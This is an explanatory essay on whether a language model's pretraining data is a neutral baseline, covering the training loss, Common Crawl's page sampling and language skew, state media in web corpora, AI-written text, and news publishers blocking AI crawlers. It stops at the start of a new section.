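# Is a Language Model's Pretraining Data a Neutral Baseline?

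## What a base model is and why some call it neutral

A base model is a language model that a developer has trained only to predict text. Building one is the first and most expensive stage in making a chatbot, and the text it learns from is called its pretraining corpus. In a later stage, post-training, the developer turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Companies write guidelines for post-training and ask people to rate the results, so values plainly enter there. Some engineers, researchers and commentators conclude that no values enter earlier. They say the base model "just reflects the internet" and any slant in the finished assistant came from post-training.

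The idea matters in practice because researchers compare a model with its base to see what post-training changed, and programmers who dislike the way commercial assistants respond look for a starting point without those habits. Whether the base model is a neutral baseline depends on what training does to a model and what text the developer trains it on.

### Predicting the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico gives two versions of the same small model a message whose writer feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the text, because nothing has taught it that the message belongs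 to a conversation. The post-trained version behaves like an assistant. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2023, Altman says a base model holds knowledge but is "not very useful", or at least not easy to use. He then describes the simplest form of post-training, in which people compare two outputs and say which is better, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards the kind they prefer.

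During pretraining the developer cuts the corpus into $N$ blocks of text, $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$, and adjusts the model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make this number as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big)$$

This is the training loss. It is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a block gives the probability of the whole block, so the inner sum is just $\log P_\theta(x^{(i)})$. Now write $\hat P(x)$ for the share of the corpus that consists of block $x$. Then

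$$L(\theta) = -\sum_x \hat P(x)\log P_\theta(x) = H(\hat P) + D(\hat P \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The first term, the entropy of the corpus, does not depend on the model, so training cannot change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the corpus's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Lowering the loss therefore means moving the model's distribution towards the corpus's. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states this result as a proposition, and Aboulalaâ (2026) derives it in the same way in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

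Suppose that in some corpus "the meeting was" is followed by "cancelled" 70% of the time and "postponed" 30% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies has an average loss of 0.61 at that point, compared with 0.69 if it gives each word 50%, and 0.76 if it gives them 90% and 10%. The loss formula does not take into account whether any meeting took place, so high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's words, "typical, not correct".

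No model reproduces its corpus exactly, and no developer would want one to, because a perfect copy of $\hat P$ would give zero probability to every passage outside the corpus. The network has to generalize from the contexts in its training data to similar new ones, and its design affects how it does so. But the training objective does not specify any position on politics, religion or good manners. Whether a base model is neutral therefore depends mostly on which texts are in its corpus and how often each appears.

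### From web pages to a corpus

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that held around 250 billion pages in late 2023, according to Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*. Developers differ in the order and detail of what they do next, but the usual steps are these:

1. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies, though a site's owner can ask it to stay out.
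2. Extraction software strips away the page's code and keeps the readable text.
3. A classifier identifies the language of each page, and the developer keeps the languages the model is to learn.
4. Filters, which may be simple rules or trained classifiers, discard pages that look like spam, pornography or poor writing.
5. Deduplication removes identical and near-identical documents, so that a text with a thousand copies no longer counts a thousand times.
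6. The developer sets the weights, meaning the share of the corpus that goes to web pages, books, code or scientific papers, and which documents the model sees more than once.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's paper on its open model of the same name, lists the number of web documents that survived each stage.

| Stage | Web documents left, in billions |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 |
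| After filtering and language identification | 38.8 |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

About one in eighty of the original documents reached the model. Many of the others were copies, so a smaller share of the distinct content was lost. For the last row, which has little to do with removing copies, the team sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality, left out low-scoring pages and allowed the best to appear up to seven times.

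Albalak and colleagues describe data selection as assigning each document a whole number, where zero removes the document, one keeps it, and anything higher repeats it. Dividing these numbers by their total gives the pretraining distribution, $\hat P$ in the formula above. In the survey's definition, a developer selects data to maximise or minimise a stated objective.

The Olmo 3 team chose its mixture of topics to score well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities. It trained many small models on different mixtures, scored each one, and used the scores to predict which mixture would do best. The winning mixture had a much larger share of science, mathematics and software than the crawl does. Choosing a mixture this way is sensible for building a capable model, but it means the balance of subjects in the corpus depends on what the team decided to test.

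### Three versions of the neutrality claim

People who call a base model neutral may mean that it reproduces the frequencies found in some body of text or some population (mirroring), or that it treats the sides of a dispute evenly, however often each side appears (impartiality). In the example of the meeting, the mirroring answer is 70 to 30 and the impartial answer is 50 to 50. The training loss favours the mirroring answer. The neutrality claim also has three versions of different strength, and people often shift between them.

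The modest version of the neutrality claim is that a base model may lean one way or another, but nobody chose the lean. Identifiable people decide what post-training teaches, whereas pretraining draws on billions of documents by people who were not writing for a model, and no employee has read more than a small fraction of them. On this view, if the model favours one party or religion, nobody intended it, so a user has less reason to suspect manipulation.

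People often take this picture for granted when they describe pretraining. In a 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the researcher David Rozado describes base models as learning from "a feed of raw web documents". Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) write in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that researchers often treat even quality filtering as a fairly neutral preparatory step, although it requires judging which text deserves inclusion. The data fed to Olmo 3 was certainly not raw. One can still make the narrower claim that developers chose rules and not opinions. How far this retreat weakens the case for neutrality depends on how the rules affect particular writers. The cases to examine are the quality filter that OpenAI built for GPT-3, the word blocklist behind the C4 corpus and the deduplication of FineWeb. Disclosure laws also matter, because outsiders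 need to know what developers chose before they can judge it.

**The corpus represents the internet, or humanity.** This version of the neutrality claim adds that the corpus is a fair sample. *How LLMs Learn*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes the training data of popular models as practically all the text on the internet. *The Soul of the Writer*, an essay on the same forum, quotes a grander claim, that GPT's behaviours "hold up a mirror to the human soul", and objects that people who write are not typical people. One reply in the discussion around the essay is that a model must pick up the features of many kinds of author to predict them all, including rare ones. If it can predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it does not matter that most players are weaker. This seems right about the range of authors a model can imitate, but a mirror must also reproduce their proportions,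 and a model able to imitate a sheep farmer may still sound like a technology journalist by default.

Some mathematical work states the same idea more carefully. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) describe the target distribution as all text available on Earth, in print or online, and the training data as a vast subset of it. They also note that developers remove harmful, copyrighted and duplicate material and adjust the mixture to raise benchmark scores, which shifts the distribution. The data then no longer satisfy their assumption of independent draws from the target. Aboulalaâ likewise distinguishes the law of all text in a language, the law of the corpus and the model, and complains that many accounts use one symbol for all three. Minimizing the loss fits the model to the corpus, but treating the corpus as representative of the language depends on the sampling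 assumption, which collecting more pages does not make true.

Gururangan and colleagues go further and argue that no corpus can be truly general-purpose, because the right selection of text depends on what the corpus is for. The contents of Common Crawl and publishers' decisions to block AI crawlers are directly relevant to the claim that pretraining data is representative. The British National Corpus is also relevant because its makers set out to design a representative sample, whereas developers of web corpora gather what they can.

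The strongest version of the neutrality claim treats the base model as a zero point and counts as bias whatever post-training adds. In *Uncensored Models*, Eric Hartford, who releases such models, argues for this kind of starting point. Hartford observes that open assistants learned their refusals from ChatGPT's answers, along with what Hartford sees as American popular culture and a progressive political slant, and argues that other cultures and factions deserve their own models. Hartford adds that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters, and that a program on a person's own computer should do what its owner asks. In Hartford's view, anyone who wants to add different values must start with a model that has none: "Without an unaligned base, we have nothing to build alignment on top of."

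Hartford's base is an assistant without the imported refusals, not a raw text predictor, but the argument assumes that the raw predictor underneath has no alignment of its own. One reader asked under the post how anybody could identify a biased answer without applying a bias in another direction. The company Nous Research uses similar language, calling its Hermes 4 models "unencumbered by censorship, and neutrally aligned". These models are also post-trained, so "neutral" here means free of restrictions that somebody else added.

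In remarks that New Atlas reported in 2023, Altman said the human raters' bias worried him most. He added that people kept asking for the base model, and he suspected that most of them wanted a model trained to their own worldview. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) found a left-of-centre lean in most conversational models but not in their base models, which seemed to support treating the base model as a zero point. But Rozado warned that the base models often answered incoherently, and that a lean from the corpus might show only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning were politically neutral.

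The best recent evidence comes from Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026). They gave seven base models and their post-trained counterparts short accounts of conflicts between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably and which less, swapping the order of the countries as well. Their clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose pretraining text they describe as mainly Chinese. The base model showed almost no overall preference for or against China, although it should have favoured China if models simply inherited the slant of their corpus. The post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

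This result is serious evidence against the view that all bias comes from the data, but weaker evidence that base models are neutral. Bladon and Bent call six of the seven base models near-neutral, but all six scored at least slightly against China, the most extreme at odds of about two to one. They also accept that a base model may have a bias that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Their zero point is impartiality between countries, and there is no particular reason to expect that from a model that accurately reflects the world's text. Opinion polls given to base models test whether such answers measure anything stable, and comparisons within the OLMo 2 family test where a lean first appears. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, raises a different difficulty, since the baseline changes with the corpus.

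Base models are also becoming harder to identify, because their training can now include instruction data. Bladon and Bent set aside the seventh base model, GLM 4, partly because they could not tell whether it had been trained on such data. The Olmo 3 team definitely used it. After the main run, they continued training the base model on 100 billion more tokens, of which about 6% were synthetic instruction data and 8% worked reasoning, much of it from other models. Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, gave a talk on this change titled *The Base Model Is Dead*. According to a summary by AI Engineer (2026), developers still need the base model but no longer see its job as only to represent human knowledge broadly.

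## Common Crawl: what the "unfiltered internet" contains

Whether pretraining data is neutral depends partly on the material developers start from, before they filter and reweight it. For most open corpora, that material is Common Crawl. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all language models. The organisation has an interest in a high figure, and several of the largest companies run their own crawlers, but its archive is the closest thing outsiders have to the raw web.

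In one sense, the archive is unfiltered. Stefan Baack of the Mozilla Foundation interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024). The director did not want to remove hate speech, for example, because a researcher might be trying to measure it. Staff make an exception for spam, because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler and someone then has to intervene manually. Otherwise they leave judgements about content to whoever downloads the data, so the archive's contents depend on how the crawler finds and ranks pages.

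### How the crawler chooses pages

The October 2026 crawl has 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. The organisation's database already listed 25 billion addresses in August 2023, so each crawl has to leave most of them out. Since 2017 the choice has depended mainly on harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely other sites link to a domain. Write $d(y,x)$ for the smallest number of links that lead from domain $y$ to domain $x$. The score of $x$ is then

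$$H(x)=\sum_{y\neq x}\frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

A domain that links directly to $x$ adds 1 to $x$'s score, a domain two links away adds a half, and a domain with no route to $x$ adds nothing. So 100 domains that link directly and 1,000 domains two links away add 600 points in total. Google's PageRank gives more weight to links from important pages, whereas harmonic centrality treats all linking domains alike. The engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality is better at avoiding spam.

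The software gives each page the score of its domain, then raises the priority of pages that are new or that it has not visited for a while. The cut-off score depends on a monthly quota. High-scoring domains have more pages included, but not all of them, so a crawl contains only part of Wikipedia. The director defended stopping at about three billion pages by arguing that a much larger crawl would include lower-ranked pages and more junk.

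The ranking favours some writers, even though nobody judges opinions in the process. Links come from people who run websites, and a forum in a small language can have many readers but hardly any links from outside. Baack argues that the method makes text from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to be included. The crawler also returns to many of the same addresses. In 2023 the engineer estimated that about half of each month's addresses had appeared before. Common Crawl (2026) counted 479 million new addresses among the 2.10 billion pages of its June crawl, so it had already visited about 77% of them.

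Common Crawl leaves out much writing regardless of its rank. The crawler does not log in, so it misses private messages, email, closed groups and most of what people write inside apps. It saves web pages but very few PDFs. Facebook has long blocked the crawler, and a growing number of news publishers now do too.

Common Crawl's staff describe its coverage more cautiously than many of the people who use its data. The engineer called the archive "reasonably representative" but said the idea that it contains the entire web was "absolutely not true". The director preferred to call it an "academic sampling of the web". Writing for the organisation in *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) gives the aim that the dataset "should be representative of the open web". Checking whether Common Crawl has met that aim would require knowing what the whole web contains and how likely each page was to be included.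 The director told Baack that even defining comprehensive coverage is a task in itself. Common Crawl publishes counts of pages, hosts and languages, but *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) points out that these describe the crawl without modelling what it samples.

### Languages and writers

Language is the easiest part of the skew to measure. The shares below come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The last column divides the first figure by the second, so a value of 1 means that a language's share of pages equals its share of speakers.

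| Language | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of the world's speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German is more overrepresented relative to its number of speakers. German has roughly twenty times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. *M-GATE* (2026) gives similar shares for the March 2026 crawl, 41.1% for English and 6.0% for German. It also warns that the language-identification software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, so some of the shortfall in Arabic and Chinese may be measurement error.

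It is harder to tell whether the excess of English comes from the crawler or from the web itself. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, which would mean that Common Crawl does not overrepresent it. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) estimates that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English, after accounting for sites with versions in several languages. By that estimate, most of the gap between English's share of Common Crawl and its share of speakers comes from the crawl. The lower figure gets some support from Baack's account, in which multilingual sites tend to send Common Crawl their English version because its machines are in the United States.

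Common Crawl has acknowledged that its data has "always been biased towards English content", and since October 2024 it has asked volunteers for starting addresses for content in other languages. Vaughan, an engineer there, reported that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 new addresses. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is small compared with a crawl of two billion pages.

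Differences between writers of the same language are harder to count. A crawler finds nothing from people who have no internet access or who write only to friends. People who do write for the open web also have particular reasons for what they mention. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) classifies how sentences in over 3 million English documents from Common Crawl portray the ethnic and other groups they mention. Among the racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative portrayals, over 20%, often in sentences with words such as "supremacist". Sentences that portrayed Arabs negatively often contained "terrorist".

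The classifier was trained on another language model's judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A likely reason for the first result is that writers seldom mention that somebody is white unless race is the subject. A model that reproduces these frequencies has learned when writers mention race, which is a poor guide to what the people they describe are like.

### Governments as authors

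State media publish in bulk, for free and with a purpose. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much web training data comes from them. They used State Media Monitor, a database that grades outlets by funding, ownership and editorial control, and reduced its seven grades to two, controlled (such as Russia's RT) and independent (such as the BBC). They used a language model to suggest site addresses for the outlets and checked the results by hand, which left 1,183. They then extracted every matching page from FineWeb, a filtered English corpus made from Common Crawl, and FineWeb-2, its counterpart for many other languages. After excluding countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, or 58 million if each page address counts only once.

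State media supplied only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%. These figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to under 0.02%. Li and colleagues attribute the last and steepest part of the change to publishers that opted out of crawling. They applied the outlets' 2025 grades to every year, but the 2022 grades give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

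Web text in small languages depends much more on state media. They account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. Independent public broadcasters supply all of the state media text in Scottish Gaelic (6.4%) and in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian (7.7%), so a high figure does not necessarily mean propaganda. But in each of these languages, a few newsrooms strongly influence the text a model is trained on.

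Li and colleagues also compared 215,984 English-language articles from government-controlled outlets in Russia with 4,066 from such outlets in Ukraine. A Russian outlet reported that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one reported that Russia "annexed" it. Matching the frequencies in this part of the corpus would favour the government that publishes more, although the two descriptions do not appear in the training data at a ratio of fifty to one, because private newspapers also write about Crimea. The modest version of the neutrality claim was that nobody chose a base model's lean. Developers may not have chosen this one, but the governments that paid for the articles wanted to persuade readers.

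Counting by web address misses state text that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched for the text itself, using about 730,000 Chinese articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department had scripted or a political study app had distributed. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, another corpus derived from Common Crawl, they found 3.1 million documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. That is 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, which helps to explain why Li and colleagues, who counted by address, attributed only 0.2% of Chinese pages to state media.

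### Whether state media changes answers

Waight and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model. They continued training Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text, on scripted news, on unscripted state-controlled news with the same topics and dates, or on random Chinese web pages from CulturaX. Each version went through the same English-language post-training and answered 144 questions about China. Compared with the version without extra text, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time. All three kinds of text moved answers in that direction, but scripted news moved them furthest. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on random web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy.

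Because the researchers changed only the extra text, this is good evidence that pretraining text can cause a political lean that survives post-training. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in practice. These articles were concentrated at the end of a small model's training, whereas in a commercial model's training data they are scattered among trillions of other tokens.

For commercial models the evidence is indirect. GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in Chinese and in English, and nine research assistants compared the answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that did not concern China. The researchers also studied 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models' answers were more likely to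 favour the government in the local language than in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. Patriotic writing by ordinary people and post-training that works better in some languages than others could each explain some of this. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone.

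Bladon and Bent found almost no preference for China in the base version of Qwen 2.5, despite its mainly Chinese corpus, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Waight and colleagues, which used a different test. Bladon and Bent had the base model choose between two countries in a conflict, while Waight and colleagues post-trained each version first and then asked open questions about China's leaders and institutions. A lean from the corpus may show only after post-training, as Rozado warned.

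### Text written by AI

Recent crawls also contain text that no person wrote. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates what share of pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contain text that AI generated or edited. It sorts the pages into broad language groups, one of which pools all pages written only in languages other than English. Such an estimate depends heavily on how well the detector works. Suppose it flags a share $q$ of all pages, catches a share $s$ of the AI-written ones, and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The true share is then

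$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If a detector flags 20% of pages and wrongly flags 2% of human-written ones, the estimated share of AI-written pages is about 20% when the detector catches 90% of them, but 31% when it catches only 60%. For languages other than English, the paper's figure for this catch rate, $s$, comes from text by 2023-era models in only some of the languages. Its non-English estimates are therefore less certain than its English ones, and its combined non-English estimate does not describe any single language.

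Both the amount and the source of this text matter to the neutrality claim. Most people who publish AI-written pages use assistants that a company has already post-trained. A base model trained on a 2026 crawl therefore learns partly from those assistants' writing, including their politeness and caution, so skipping post-training doesn't provide a starting point free of those habits.

### The least biased sample available

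A defender can reasonably reply that every corpus is a selection and that Common Crawl may be the least biased one available. A hand-picked library would reflect the taste of whoever picked it, whereas the June 2026 crawl drew on 33.6 million registered domains regardless of their owners' beliefs. Anyone can download the archive and look for its faults, and Baack, who wants more curation, credits it with making language models easier to scrutinise.

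But a sample can be more or less biased only relative to some target. If the target is the world's speakers, developers could get closer by giving Arabic more weight and German less. Reweighting helps less with small languages. FineWeb-2 has about 166,000 Uyghur pages, and repeating them all ten times would leave state media's share of the Uyghur text at 17.8%. Opinion pollsters can count young men double when too few of them answer, but only if some do. Similarly, reweighting can't make up for people who have written nothing that a crawler can reach. The reply gives developers a sensible reason to start from Common Crawl, but it does not make the resulting model a neutral baseline for measuring everyone else's bias.

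## Publishers that block AI crawlers: who leaves the corpus

Common Crawl lacks some writing because no crawler can reach it, and some because its owners have told crawlers to stay away. Since 2023, news publishers have turned crawlers away far more often than most other sites have, mainly to keep control of work they sell. Their refusals also change the mix of text that remains.

### How a site refuses a crawler

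A site owner usually refuses with robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of the site. The convention dates from 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, formally adopted it in 2022. Each set of rules names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it may or may not visit. The following file bars GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI, from every page and leaves the site open to all other crawlers:

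```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The owner has to name the right crawlers. Common Crawl's is called CCBot, so this file would not stop Common Crawl from copying the site, and OpenAI could then take the pages from Common Crawl's archive. Google lets publishers withhold text from its chatbot Gemini by blocking the name Google-Extended. But Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* explains that this does not keep the text out of AI Overviews, the summaries in Google's search results. To keep it out, a publisher would have to block the crawler that Google's search engine depends on.

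Nothing in the robots.txt standard forces a crawler to comply. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tracked 130 self-declared bots visiting 36 websites at the researchers' institution over 40 days. On one busy site, the researchers tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, and bots complied less as the rules tightened. AI crawlers complied more than search engines' crawlers but less than those of marketing firms. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a compliant bot's name. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that smaller tests have found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obey robots.txt. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the best-known crawlers comply, but not that crawlers in general do.

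Other barriers work even if the crawler's operator does not cooperate. A paywall withholds articles from anyone who has not paid. A server can refuse requests from known crawlers, and companies that deliver pages on a site's behalf, such as Cloudflare, sell tools for this. If such a company turns blocking on by default, a site can drop out of new crawls without its owner having thought about AI.

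The consultancy FT Strategies, in *robots.txt as strategic intent analysis of large publishers practices and policies*, distinguishes these technical barriers from per-crawl charges and from licences, under which a publisher grants access by contract. Publishers can also attach machine-readable licence terms to their pages, but as with robots.txt, a developer has to choose to read them. In March 2026, the news industry's technical standards body recommended thirteen ways to express an opt-out, according to IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. A large publisher can keep up with such a list more easily than a local paper can.

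### Which sites refuse

Few sites barred AI crawlers before OpenAI announced GPTBot in the summer of 2023. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published the first large audit of what followed, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024). It traced the history of 14,000 web domains behind three open corpora. In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one of the AI or archiving organisations the study tracked. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sites it was 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group it had risen from 3% to nearly 45% in a year.

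The audit also found that sites' terms of service often conflicted with their robots.txt files. In C4, one of the three corpora, terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the tokens, while robots.txt restricted it for about 5%. Most crawlers cannot act on terms of service, so the robots.txt figure is a better guide to what they leave out, although the terms of service figure may be closer to what owners want.

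In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) asked whether reputable news sites and misinformation sites block AI crawlers at different rates. They checked the robots.txt files of 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites for rules against 63 AI crawlers. The classifications came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets by hand for accuracy and political leaning.

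Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. More than a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file, which leaves crawlers free to access them. Counting all working sites lowers the shares to about 58% and 7%.

In archived robots.txt files, the share of reputable sites barring an AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. Reputable publishers also seem to respond to news about AI companies. In July 2024, a month after reports that the search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of them went from partly allowing its crawler to barring it.

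Popular sites block more often, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups but not all of it. The researchers found similar blocking rates in both groups among roughly the 10,000 most visited sites, but a clear difference below that rank.

A further test found a smaller contrast between reputable and misinformation sites. The researchers requested homepages under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and compared the responses with those to a neutral name. Similar shares of the two groups refused ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites. Under an older Anthropic name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. So some misinformation sites block AI crawlers, and a study of robots.txt alone misses them.

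Newer counts confirm that blocking is much more common in news than elsewhere. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026) covered the 10,000 most visited sites and could read robots.txt files from 6,368 of them. It initially reported that 25.2% of sites blocked GPTBot, but that figure included 715 sites that refused to serve the file. Under the robots.txt standard, crawlers should treat such a refusal as permission, so the corrected rate is 16.8%.

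| Sites | Bar GPTBot | Bar CCBot | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million most visited, August–September 2025 | 10.6% | 9.5% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 10,000 most visited, November 2026 | 16.8% | 17.8% | AnswerIndex |
| Reputable news sites, May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation sites, May 2025 | 4.8% | 3.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |

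FT Strategies found that 57 of 70 large publishers completely bar at least one AI crawler. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that some, including Reuters and Time, now admit only crawlers they have approved. The Wall Street Journal began disallowing bots by default in November 2026, according to Deck (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*.

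### What refusal does to the mix

Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents from reputable news sites and 100 from misinformation sites. The developer now removes every site that bars any AI crawler, and the two groups lose 60.0% and 9.1% of their text. The new ratio of misinformation to reputable text is

$$\frac{100\,(1-0.091)}{100\,(1-0.600)}=\frac{90.9}{40.0}\approx 2.3$$

Misinformation's share of this text has risen from half to 69%. Equal starting amounts are unrealistic, but the ratio of misinformation to the rest of the text grows by the same factor whatever the starting amounts. If misinformation made up 10% of the text before, it makes up 20% afterwards.

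The calculation assumes that crawlers obey refusals, that sites which refuse have as much text on average as sites which don't, and that the developer deletes pages collected before the refusal. A developer that downloads new Common Crawl snapshots loses only the sites that bar CCBot, and the factor falls to 1.9. Older snapshots still contain pages from sites that have since barred CCBot, so a corpus built from many years of crawls loses mainly recent news.

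Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not inspect any training data, so their results show what site owners request, not what models are trained on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same division among 3,668 news outlets, where 55.4% of those rated high for factual reporting barred GPTBot, against 3.7% of those rated low. They also examined the FineWeb corpus and found that the share of tokens from highly factual outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 crawls to 0.26% in the 2025 crawls.

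That is roughly the decline we would expect if half of these outlets had left. But the rest of the web also changed over those five years, and the researchers do not claim that blocking caused the decline.

The political effect is less certain. Outlets rated politically neutral blocked GPTBot most often, at 58.0%, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning outlets. When sites were instead classified by which voters shared their links on Twitter, those with strongly Democratic and strongly Republican audiences had similarly low blocking rates, around 7%. These results suggest that blocking removes politically neutral outlets from the corpus more than it shifts the corpus to one side.

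Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that hyperpartisan sites' share of FineWeb grew, but their estimates of the relative increase range from 12% to 55% depending on the comparison. They found that another measure of quality, the proportion of FineWeb that a classifier judged educational, rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

### Training with and without the missing text

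In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between two otherwise identical models, one trained with text from sites that have opted out and one whose developer honoured the opt-outs. They used FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb selected for educational value. Excluding every site that barred an AI crawler in January 2025 removed 8% of the tokens. It also reduced the share of news articles and of science and technology pages in the corpus, and increased the share of personal blogs.

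The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of each version. Over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. One test accounts for the compliant model's lead. On the other nine, it averaged 41.1 and the model trained on everything 41.4. Both differences are small, and the difference stayed small when the researchers removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out.

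In narrower areas, the compliant model was worse at facts that come from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead. It was also worse at medicine, because several large medical publishers had opted out. Adding the missing medical text at the end of a compliant model's training raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0.

Removing news probably did little harm because other sites repeat it. The share of documents containing a 50-word match with a New York Times page fell only from 0.35% to 0.27% after filtering, and many of the remaining matches were republished articles. A publisher can therefore block AI crawlers and still have some of its text enter the corpus through other sites.

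These experiments tested ability and did not measure political lean or whose wording the model had picked up. Two models can know the same facts and describe them differently. FineWeb-Edu's filter for educational pages has probably also removed much of the misinformation that would otherwise replace the blocked publishers' pages. The near-zero result is good evidence that developers can honour opt-outs with little loss of ability, but weak evidence that the balance of viewpoints stays the same.

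Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre applied the policy at full scale when they trained Apertus, a family of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). In January 2025 the team collected robots.txt files from the largest English and non-English domains and applied them retroactively to all pages from 2013 to 2024. It removed all text that a site had blocked for even one of the listed AI crawlers, including text from publishers that had blocked only OpenAI. Where the team could find no file, it treated the text as available.

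Applying robots.txt opt-outs retroactively removed about 8% of the English tokens from Apertus's corpus and 4% of the tokens in other languages, mostly the major European ones. Apertus still performs close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, but its corpus differs from one built by the usual practice of checking robots.txt only at the time of the crawl. Both corpora can be described as "the internet", and which one a model learns from depends on how its developer interprets a publisher's refusal.

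### Who can afford to refuse

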